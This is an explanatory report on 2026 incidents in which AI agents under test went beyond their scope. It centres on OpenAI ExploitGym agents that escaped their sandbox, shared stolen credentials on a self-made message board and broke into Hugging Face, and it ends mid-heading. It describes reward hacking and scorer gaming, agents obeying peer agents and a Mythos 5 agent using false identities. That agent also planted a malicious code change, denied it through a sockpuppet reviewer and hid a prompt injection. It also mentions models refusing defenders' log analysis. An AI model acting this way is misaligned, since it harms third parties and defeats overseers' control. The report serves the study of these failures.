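After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues studied began at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. About three hours later, agents had reached a public website through the rebuilt Artifactory. On July 8, they also found a new way to leave each other messages. Within three hours of the first message on what became the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

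On July 9, agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the public. The application ran CyberGym, a hacking test related to ExploitGym. The agents had freer internet access from this application and used it as their base for the attack. The same day, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes.

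Agents in several runs had inferred that Hugging Face might host material that would help them cheat on the test. On July 10, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. It confirmed that they could be used to change the users' accounts and posted the credentials on the message board, where every other agent could get them.

The break-in at Hugging Face itself began the next morning, July 11, at 04:38 UTC, when an agent abused the system that processes uploaded datasets to make a production server expose confidential data, including credentials. At 16:07, an agent ran its own command on a production server for the first time. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one such server to administrator-level access in several clusters, which are groups of servers that a company manages together.

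A mistake at Hugging Face made this easier. One stolen credential opened several clusters because its account had far more authority than it needed, as noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains.

Around 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the last of the eleven that had done the most to coordinate the attack. Wijk and colleagues do not know why but suspect that something outside the agents ended the runs. The remaining agents downloaded a private 731-megabyte file on July 12 and private source code on July 13, the day Hugging Face cut off their access. The attack had lost its main coordinators a day and a half before the defenders ended it, which may have limited the damage.

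### Ordinary tool use and break-ins

Much of what the agents did would have been unremarkable in another context. The distinction between access and authorisation shows which steps were break-ins.

| Step | What gave the agents access | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Installing packages | A login from OpenAI | Yes |
| Leaving notes for other agents | The login for installing packages | None, but no break-in was necessary |
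| Reaching the internet through Artifactory | Flaws in Artifactory | None: they broke through the sandbox's limits |
| Finding exposed credentials | Public web pages | Anyone may read such pages, but these agents were not supposed to be online |
| Logging in with those credentials | Valid logins | None from the owners: a break-in |
| Storing data on public websites | Services open to everyone | Ordinary use of the sites, but for an unauthorised purpose |
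| Taking over the Modal customer's application | An application left open to the public | None: a break-in |
| Running commands on Hugging Face's servers | Flaws in Hugging Face's software | None: a break-in |
| Entering more of Hugging Face's systems | Credentials taken from its servers | None: a break-in |

Some of the break-ins did not require a new software flaw because the agents used valid credentials, like the hypothetical office agent that found a colleague's password. In a passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face described its weaknesses as familiar ones that a capable human attacker could also have found. It thought the difference was the scale. Most of the agents' actions led nowhere, but they tried so many routes that some worked.

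### Why accounts of the duration differ

Published accounts put the length of the attack at anything from a weekend to several months, mostly because they measure different things. Hugging Face's technical timeline runs from the first action its staff recovered to the last, including the two days before the agents got into the company's own servers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline at length.

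| Period, ending at 14:14 UTC on July 13 | Start (UTC) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| All the actions that Hugging Face recovered | July 9, 02:28 | 4.5 days |
| Since a production server first revealed confidential data | July 11, 04:38 | 2.4 days |
| Since an agent first ran a command on a production server | July 11, 16:07 | 1.9 days |

The middle figure matches Hugging Face's statement that the agents spent about two and a half days inside its infrastructure. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face wrote "over a weekend", which fits because July 11 and 12 were a Saturday and a Sunday. On July 9, the date Fortune (2026) gave for the entry into Hugging Face's servers, the agents were still setting up their base in the Modal customer's application. They first ran commands in that application at 04:01 that day according to noze's records, and at 08:30 according to OpenAI's.

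Fortune also reported that the agents had worked together for months before the attack. Agents had exchanged messages since May, but they were working on different tasks, and OpenAI's rebuild had erased the old board. The evidence suggests a recurring behaviour and shows no sign of a plan in May to attack Hugging Face in July.

### How many agents, and which models

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

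Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' individual actions. According to noze, 7,677 of them (44%) took place on July 11. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions largely from logs that the agents had left in the Modal customer's application, so the true total may be higher.

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on OpenAI's internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which would be around 35 of the 700. Sol seems to have accounted for a larger share of the message board's use. A search for agents that had used the board found 1,074 records from the internal model and 122 (about 10%) from Sol.

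The internal model is similar in scale to Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI never intended to release it. Its agents found the 14 credentials and carried out the main sequence of break-ins. Sol's agents played a smaller part. One ran code on a different production server but failed to get further, and others copied rows from private datasets. Sol was a commercial product, though the version in the test had fewer safeguards.

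These figures are estimates. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to delegate most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The researchers caught these agents making errors, expect to have missed others, and cannot rule out that the agents misled them. The number of messages is probably more reliable than the number of attackers, because counting attackers required judging what each agent was doing. OpenAI also chose the period the researchers examined and could remove non-public information from their findings. They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they note.

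### How the companies found out

Several of Hugging Face's own security tools picked up signs of the attack, but its systems did not rate them as urgent enough or connect them quickly, according to noze. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that when Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attackers' logs with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, the models refused much of the work. Their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own machines.

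On July 16, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in. The company had informed law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. The next day, OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the incident had affected its data.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity there. Over the next few hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained administrator control of a cluster. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and used material that earlier agents had left behind. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. By the early hours of July 20, they had removed 22 administrator accounts agents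 had created and disabled 311 repositories agents had used for messages.

Later on July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. The two companies had been investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in, and it had seen the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service during its own investigation.

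OpenAI made this public on July 21 and said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The team had discovered the activity in OpenAI's own network, but OpenAI confirmed the connection to Hugging Face only by talking to Hugging Face, a week after the attack there had ended. Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the main US law against computer hacking. He compared the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and led to its author's conviction.

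### The damage

OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's timeline together establish the following:

- **Servers.** Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Strictly speaking, these were "workers", the units of server software that process datasets. The agents also took full control of at least one of the machines underneath.
- **Source code.** They downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed a private repository and proposed a code change, but nobody merged or released it.
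- **Credentials.** They took credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, databases, code storage and staff messaging, and dozens of keys to outside services.
- **Customers' data.** They accessed five customer datasets, and they read technical records of searches that customers had made.
- **Other services.** They used four accounts on four other services. In its July update, OpenAI explained that one account served as a relay and a base and another as storage, while the agents only read data from the other two. Modal's own systems remained intact, as the company told Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).
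- **OpenAI.** The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or the working of its products. The company did have to rebuild part of its research infrastructure.

Hugging Face at first described the five datasets as containing solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym. In a later version of its timeline, the company says only that the datasets' names and files suggest a connection to the two tests. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the public models, datasets or software packages on its site. The agents read an internal database but did not change it, and network records show no bulk copying from it.

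Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such findings have limits. Some data may have left the system even if the logs investigators reviewed show no bulk copying. The absence of a tampered release also doesn't mean the agents couldn't have made one, and their access would have allowed much worse damage than they caused.

The agents do not seem to have been trying to destroy anything at Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's timeline, told Forlini that whenever an agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services, it requested a simulation instead of the real action. Hugging Face still had to rebuild the affected servers and replace the stolen credentials, and it advised its users to replace their own access tokens as a precaution.

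## August 2026: why the OpenAI agents did it

Two reports on the causes of the Hugging Face break-in appeared on August 26. OpenAI based its report on its models' training records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, based theirs on the agents' actions and reasoning during the attack. OpenAI blames an unusual combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for very long periods, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. It also found that its training had rewarded similar behaviour before the test began.

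### Rewards for the wrong route

After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning and actions of its models in millions of past runs. In one training task, an agent had to write its own version of a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and check whether the outputs matched. The agent found a flaw in the set-up that gave it direct access to the hidden copy, and submitted an exact duplicate. The duplicate earned the reward, so training strengthened this behaviour.

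Another agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site. The instructions required the post's "updated" time to read noon on April 22, 2025, but the interface had no way to set a time. The agent explored the machine it was running on and found a program with administrator rights. It used those rights to change the time, and it too earned the reward.

In both cases, the reward depended on the result and not on how the agent got it. OpenAI says it is hard to separate cheating from acceptable shortcuts in training, because developers often want an agent to find an efficient shortcut. Most of the cheating it found was more mundane, such as looking up answers on public websites or in a project's saved history.

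Faulty tasks reinforce this behaviour especially strongly. A common form of reinforcement learning strengthens each attempt according to how far its score exceeds the average. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a task, scoring 1 for success and 0 for failure. If 60 honest attempts and one cheat succeed, the average is 0.61, each success beats it by 0.39, and the cheat gets 1/61 of the total reinforcement. If the task is impossible to solve honestly and only the cheat succeeds, the average is 0.01, so the cheat beats it by 0.99 and gets all the reinforcement. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks but says it cannot ensure that every task in such large training runs is solvable as intended. Its agents were particularly likely to probe their surroundings when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken.

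### More probing as training went on

OpenAI found that agents probed computer systems outside the limits of their tasks more often as training progressed. It measured this during part of one training run that contributed to the internal model behind most of the attack. Cheating also increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

The increase is what we would expect if rewards were strengthening the behaviour, but it has other possible explanations. The model was becoming more skilled, so it may have found more openings without becoming more inclined to look for them. The mix of tasks, or the number of broken ones, could also have changed. OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make its review better at spotting such behaviour, but this should have raised the count throughout the run, so it doesn't explain the increase. A second training run that withheld rewards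 for out-of-scope successes would be a better test, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

Still, agents were behaving similarly in training two months before the attack. On May 13, one of them needed a file that it could not find. It guessed that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face, searched the site, and tried to get the file with a credential that a Hugging Face user had accidentally exposed. The agent was allowed to use the internet, but not a stranger's account. According to OpenAI, the habit of using Artifactory, the package service, to reach the internet also developed while the internal model was training.

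### Persistence and time

OpenAI values persistence because difficult work often takes a long time. In ExploitGym, its models rarely gave up on a task, and they used methods further outside the rules as they went on. To measure its models' full capabilities, OpenAI gave the agents different amounts of reasoning, in some cases far more than its products allow. It found that agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to use the message board.

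This seems to conflict with the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which agents overstepped their authorisation about equally often at low and high effort. But every task in that experiment had a permitted route, which many of the ExploitGym agents lacked. When there is no permitted route, more effort mostly gives an agent more time to look for an unauthorised one.

That extra time could have a large effect even if the agent never became more willing to break rules. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of discovering the board in each hour of work. The chance that it has found the board is about 2% after two hours and about 52% after three days (1 − 0.99⁷²). OpenAI's result therefore does not show that longer reasoning makes a model more willing to break rules. The distinction may not matter much to a developer, since the longer run is more dangerous either way.

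### The unsolved tasks

ExploitGym's realism makes impossible tasks likely, because it can be hard to tell in advance whether a real flaw is serious enough to support an attack. Wang and colleagues built the test from flaws in real software, with configurable defences. They point out that many earlier methods for automatically developing attacks assumed a particular kind of flaw or switched off certain defences.

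According to OpenAI, the 198 tasks that no model had ever solved supplied 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, although they made up only 22% of the test's 898 tasks. If agents discussed D tasks in total, then 0.93D were among the 198 unsolved tasks and 0.07D were among the 700 solved ones. Dividing one rate by the other gives

(0.93D / 198) ÷ (0.07D / 700) ≈ 47.

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed on the board as a solved one. Because the 93% is rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 44 to 51. Even if the agents discussed all 198 unsolved tasks, they can have discussed at most about 15 of the 700 solved ones (2%), for a total of about 213.

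The association is very strong, but it does not prove that impossible tasks caused the behaviour. Agents that solve their tasks can submit their answers and stop, so those with unsolved tasks have more time to find the board. A very difficult but solvable task would have the same effect, and the 198 may include some. The unsolved tasks may also differ in other ways, such as the kind of software involved. The 93% is a share of tasks, so a task that one agent mentioned once counts as much as one that occupied dozens of agents.

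An impossible task alone was also not enough to bring an agent to the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Even if there were only 20,000, spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task. Only about 1,200 agents used the main board, so most agents with unsolved tasks must have stayed away or never found it.

The records of individual agents make a causal link more plausible. Wijk and colleagues describe how agents that could not use their assigned flaw looked for other versions of the software or for instructions online. The search led them to Artifactory, where they noticed traces of other agents. One agent founded the main board after concluding that its flaw could not reveal the flag, and its first message asked for ideas. To measure the effect, researchers would need to give the same model possible and impossible versions of otherwise similar tasks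 and compare how often it left its sandbox.

### An investigation on OpenAI's premises

Anthropic's researchers edited the records of their incidents and watched what the models did next. The independent investigators, Wijk and colleagues, could not do the same because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal model after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore had to rely on what the agents had already done and written.

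The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, the last ending on August 16, and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They began with the records of about 80 agents, then received about 200 more. OpenAI had selected these records by searching for signs of the intrusion, so on their second visit the investigators checked how much was missing. They took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. At first they could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the records covered roughly 30% of the activity.

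OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them nearly 1,200 records, some of which they already had. This time, OpenAI included every agent that a simple search had linked to the main board. The final collection had about 1,300 records, and the investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that wrote them. They estimate that the collection covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The later findings are therefore much less likely to reflect OpenAI's choice of examples, although some of the analysis from the earlier visits used only 10 to 30 records.

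The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and almost all the records dated from July 7 or later. The investigation covered seven questions, about the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues state that they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, so OpenAI is the only source for the account of the training causes.

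OpenAI had the right to make redactions, and removed some details about how it had trained and used the internal model. It also allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

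GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. It sometimes seemed biased in favor of the agents it was studying. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's private code, with a misleadingly innocent description, but Sol's account did not make clear that the agent was being deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change. The investigators found no specific evidence of lying, but they worry that Sol's summaries were too charitable. If so, the summaries may understate the evidence that agents knowingly broke rules and exaggerate the evidence that they had ethical hesitations.

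### The reasons agents gave

To learn why agents joined the attack, the investigators had Sol analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, about 8:00 to 9:00 UTC on July 11. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
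| To gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| To restart the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications in detail. The sample also includes only agents that joined an attack already under way, and those that started it may have had different reasons. The message board's founder was the first to take an interest in Hugging Face, where it had found a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym, the related hacking test.

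Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help them. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that records of earlier attempts might contain something new even if every attempt had failed. It had plenty of its budget left and thought it could "help broader ecosystem". The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or credentials fit Omohundro's prediction that agents with many different goals will seek the same resources. But they had learned from one another that these resources were useful, so they are weaker evidence for the prediction than 66 independent cases would be.

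### Answers or information about the scorer

The two reports describe the purpose of the attack differently. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat "by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues classed roughly 60% of the 100 agents as joining mainly to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick it, and roughly 30% as joining mainly to find solutions or other agents' records.

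The difference is partly one of emphasis. Since 97 agents wanted information about the scorer and 89 wanted solutions or records, at least 86 wanted both. A record of an earlier attempt could contain a solution and also show how the scorer had treated it. The investigators found the two motives hard to separate.

But most of the agents did not need an answer key. In *the hugging face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra explains that she had expected to find agents stealing answers. Instead, she and her colleagues learned that the agents had quickly found a shortcut to the correct flag for any task. The agents believed the flag would not be enough, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the second check, on whether they had used the assigned flaw. Much of the attack on Hugging Face was therefore an attempt to learn how to pass that check. OpenAI had left it out, and according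 to the investigators, the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The agents also tried to mislead the automatic scorer more directly, but both reports found little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

The OpenAI agents continued after finding the answer because they did not expect it to earn them a pass. This suggests they had learned a goal closer to "get a passing score" than to "find the flag". That goal is even further from the intended objective, an honest measurement of their skill. The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents were wrong about whether their targets were real or within scope, whereas the OpenAI agents were wrong about how OpenAI would score them. That mistake gave the OpenAI agents a reason to attack but no grounds for thinking they were allowed to.

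### Why the agents helped one another

Some agents risked their own scores to help others, so a desire for a high score doesn't fully explain the attack. Wijk and colleagues found agents volunteering for experiments that could end their runs and would mainly benefit the other agents on the board. Coordinating agents recruited volunteers who had little time left, and sometimes put considerable pressure on them. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed. It believed it had already spoiled its own chances and reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

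Other agents put their own tasks first. The agent that had proposed one type of experiment abandoned its own attempt at it minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit. But the investigators did not notice any agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing, and most agents shared their discoveries freely.

OpenAI had trained its models to work together using a collaboration tool, where helping another agent helps to complete a shared job. OpenAI found that, in rare cases during training, agents also learned to communicate when the tool was switched off. An agent would leave a note in a shared place, often as a reminder to itself or to test the system. Another agent would find the note, realise that other agents were present, and start using the same place to collaborate. Training then reinforced this behaviour.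 In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

OpenAI believes that the behaviour generalised from training with the official tool. This would be a form of goal misgeneralisation. If every agent that makes contact during training is a colleague on the same job, "help your colleagues" and "help any agent you meet" earn the same reward. The two goals called for different behaviour in ExploitGym, where each agent was supposed to complete its own task alone. The CoinRun agent's training had similarly failed to distinguish reaching the coin from running to the right. An OpenAI researcher suggested a similar explanation to the independent investigators, whose remit did not include testing it.

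Once in contact, the agents also began giving each other something like orders. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Notes on a package server have no authority under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, but the agents developed rules about which agent owned each piece of work and when one could veto another's plan. Some treated the absence of a veto as permission to proceed, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object.

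### Agents that knew the attack was out of scope

The ExploitGym instructions clearly restricted each agent to its assigned flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another approach. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that they were going beyond these instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators saw no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task.

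Many of the OpenAI agents already understood what they were authorised to do and continued anyway. This is the clearest difference from Anthropic's incidents, where completely correcting a model's false beliefs could stop it, at least in replays. One OpenAI agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

In its reasoning, that agent mentions two of the causes OpenAI identified, the impossible task and the influence of other agents. Its decision to continue is an example of the third, persistence. We don't know how many agents reasoned this way, because the investigators looked for recognition of scope in only 10 to 30 records. An agent's written reasons may also be incomplete. But such statements are hard to explain as a simple misunderstanding of the task.

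### The few that held back

At least one agent refused to take part because it noticed that another agent had probably uploaded harmful datasets to Hugging Face and judged this to be malicious. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it, though some may have done so only briefly.

Other agents ruled out only particular actions. One obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's servers. It decided against both because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials to explore the company's systems. Another found that it could send email from the hijacked application at Modal, the cloud provider, and considered asking a researcher for access to a private dataset. It first asked the board for permission. A different agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of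 a person to gain access, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed.

The agent that vetoed a polite email to a stranger appears to be the one that had found the 14 Hugging Face credentials and devised the first successful attack on the company's servers. Wijk and colleagues found several such cases in which ethical concerns changed an agent's methods, but these concerns very rarely kept an agent out of the attack.

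The investigators searched all the records and found that no agent tried to alert a person and only three to six considered it. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another wondered whether it could notify someone, then noted that there was no user in its conversation. The agents did not look for another way to reach a human, although they had spent days finding ways to reach many other systems. When one agent saw a private key exposed in some logs, it called for urgent containment on the message board, which the agent that had exposed the key probably read.

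## August 2026: the British tests and other developers' disclosures

During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent vetoed another's plan to email a researcher. Two weeks later, an agent in a test by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote to strangers under false names and tried to get them to accept or run harmful code. AISI looks for dangerous abilities in advanced models before they are released to the public. It published its *Incident Report* (2026) on August 4, and within two days OpenAI and Meta had disclosed cases of their own.

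### The task and its limits

AISI tests hacking skill on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that mimic real ones. In this exercise, it compared an existing range with a new, harder one, using seven models and 122 runs in total. OpenAI (2026) reported the same day that each agent had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. The instructions identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope.

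AISI also deliberately gave the agents open access to the internet, so that they could download their own tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. Like the developers in their own hacking tests, it switched off the models' classifiers. It did not tell the agents what they could and could not do online. AISI says earlier models had not made it clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

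The agents were therefore authorised to use the internet, but only for a purpose that nobody had spelled out. They could have been unsure whether minor steps were allowed, such as opening an account with an outside service, but that explanation is much less plausible for impersonating people.

### How often agents overstepped

AISI found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test across ten of the runs. Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published a harmful package during one of Anthropic's tests.

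| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The other five models, which AISI did not name, had no incidents, but this is weak evidence that they are safer. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model that overstepped as often as Mythos 5 would have no incidents in nine independent runs about 12% of the time.

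The gap between Mythos 5 and Sol is less likely to be due to luck. If both had been equally likely to overstep and the runs had been independent, there would have been only about a 2% chance of Sol accounting for at most one of the ten runs. But the runs were not independent, because some agents used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Most of the 19 actions were also part of a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

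The overall rate of 8% is about 1,900 times the rate in Anthropic's July search, which found six harmful runs in 141,006. But AISI included failed attempts and fairly minor actions, while Anthropic counted runs in which a model entered a real organisation's systems. Still, every agent in AISI's test had an open connection and a hard task, and the result supports the suspicion that the rate can be high under those conditions even when the average is tiny.

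### False identities and a harmful code change

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for keywords from the exercise and found an open-source project on GitHub. The developer's email address used a domain that the agent had seen in its sandbox's records, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The match was a coincidence, and the project had nothing to do with the test, but the agent concluded that infecting the project would give it control of a machine in the exercise.

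Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer, one of the people who look after it, has to approve it. To get that approval, the agent researched the maintainers, opened an account under a false identity, and proposed what looked like an ordinary bug fix but contained harmful code. It also used invented names when it emailed two developers and sent them files. The agent carried out a prompt injection attack itself by hiding instructions in a bug report for any AI coding tool that might read them.

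Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the harmful code and publicly warned the maintainer. The agent denied the accusation, altered the code, and claimed the harmful part had been left in by accident. It then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. A summary of its reasoning, which Willison (2026) reproduces, shows it planning when to post the reviewer's comment so that the two accounts would not appear to be working together.

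Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI agent. He told Reuters that the replies from the two accounts made him start to doubt his own conclusion. He ran the code in his own sandbox and confirmed it was harmful, and the maintainer rejected the change.

AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, though some had limited effects. For example, the agent briefly had access to the sandbox of a suspicious user who tested its code. AISI warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were alert, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

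The agent did most of this with everyday office tools such as email, file transfers and website comments. It tried to persuade a maintainer who was entitled to grant it access, whereas the hypothetical office agent relied on a colleague's password. A busier or more trusting maintainer might have agreed.

### Whether the agent knew the people were real

AISI describes the evidence on this question as mixed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that the agent at one point reasoned that the year was probably 2026 and that GitHub was "genuinely real". Yet it seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 had made a similar mistake about a real company. In Anthropic's test the same month, Mythos 5 had taken the year 2026 as proof that someone had staged its environment.

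The agent's lies do not show whether it thought the maintainer was a real person, because it had just as much reason to deceive a scripted character guarding the flag. But its instructions described simulated networks, so it had little basis for assuming that the exercise included scripted characters. As in Anthropic's incidents, a false belief and a willingness to act on weak evidence may both have contributed.

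A mistake by AISI may have made agents more likely to overstep. In a number of runs, it gave agents on the new range the instructions for the old one, which led them to believe, wrongly, that they could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. Their position was much like that of the OpenAI agents given impossible ExploitGym tasks. However, agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

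### Agents that shared accounts

In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent left its GitHub login in a public place so that other agents working on the same challenge could use it. It then added instructions on how they should coordinate. Later agents found and used these accounts.

GPT-5.6 Sol also reused a GitHub token that OpenAI says another company's agent had left publicly accessible. AISI attributes any of the 19 actions to only one other model, Mythos 5, so that was presumably the agent. One developer's model thus gave another developer's model access to an account without any person arranging it.

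OpenAI had traced its agents' unauthorised cooperation to training with an official collaboration tool. The AISI case shows that such cooperation is not limited to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's explanation could still be right, because Anthropic may also have trained its models to work together.

Sol used the token to find out whether a machine in the range was checking GitHub for updates. It also registered accounts with outside network services. Its other out-of-scope action was to make a server holding harmful files reachable from the public internet. The files targeted software inside the range, the setup did not work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server. AISI counted both actions as unsanctioned because they involved real services outside the range and the task did not require them. Four Mythos 5 runs exposed attack software to the internet in a similar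 way.

The out-of-scope activity took place between July 25 and July 28. AISI discovered it on the morning of July 28, when a general security tool flagged data leaving a test system through a network that hides the origin of traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but nobody had been monitoring the agents' actions in real time. Unlike OpenAI's agents, none of these agents tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the tester's own systems.

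### OpenAI's two further cases

On August 4, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in tests by outside partners. One was Sol's part in the AISI test, so adding OpenAI's two cases to AISI's would count that event twice. AISI had deliberately given Sol internet access, and in the other case the access came from a configuration mistake. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) nevertheless describes both as escapes.

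In that other case, Irregular, the company that had built the exercises in Anthropic's incidents, was running capture-the-flag tests on OpenAI's models. The instructions told the models to find hidden information in a simulated environment and stated that they had no internet access, but they did. The fictional target's name happened to match a real website's address, and a model broke into that site through what appeared to be a basic weakness. It also found and used credentials for operating the site.

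OpenAI attributes the break-in to the model mistaking the site for part of the simulation. It has not published the kind of replays that led Anthropic to doubt its own first explanation, so OpenAI's explanation should count as preliminary. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way.

The incident closely resembles the Opus 4.7 one, including a coincidence of names. OpenAI did not identify the website or the model. Opus 4.7's target had suspected traces of other AI agents, so both models may have attacked the same company, but nothing public confirms a connection.

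### Meta and Moonshot AI

Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, as Reuters (2026) reported. Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular that had given the model internet access. In a statement quoted by Shepparton News, it said the model had exploited a weakness in an outside service "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies". Irregular linked the break-in to the same fault in its testing environment that had affected Anthropic.

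Much less is known about this case than about the others. Meta has not named the affected company or identified the systems the model entered (eSecurity Planet, *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*). The news site The Information, citing unnamed sources, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. A letter to Meta from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) repeats that name and describes the test as a capture-the-flag exercise. According to the AI Incident Database, however, Meta had not publicly confirmed which model it was.

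The case involving the Chinese company Moonshot AI is milder, and the company has not confirmed it. Frontier Security, a US research firm, was testing Moonshot's Kimi K3 with hacking challenges and software that AISI publishes. The model found that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the published files for the test, and read the answers. News outlets including Reuters, in a story carried by The Standard, reported the firm's findings. Moonshot declined to comment to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 for its article *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”* (2026).

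Frontier Security described this as Kimi K3 bypassing its sandbox. AISI replied that users are responsible for configuring the software. According to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, Frontier Security had not meant to provide internet access, but the network settings allowed connections to GitHub so that the test machine could obtain software. Kimi K3 cheated by using a connection that was already open, and it did not attack anyone. The case still matters because anyone can download Kimi K3 and run it without Moonshot's supervision.

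### The cases compared

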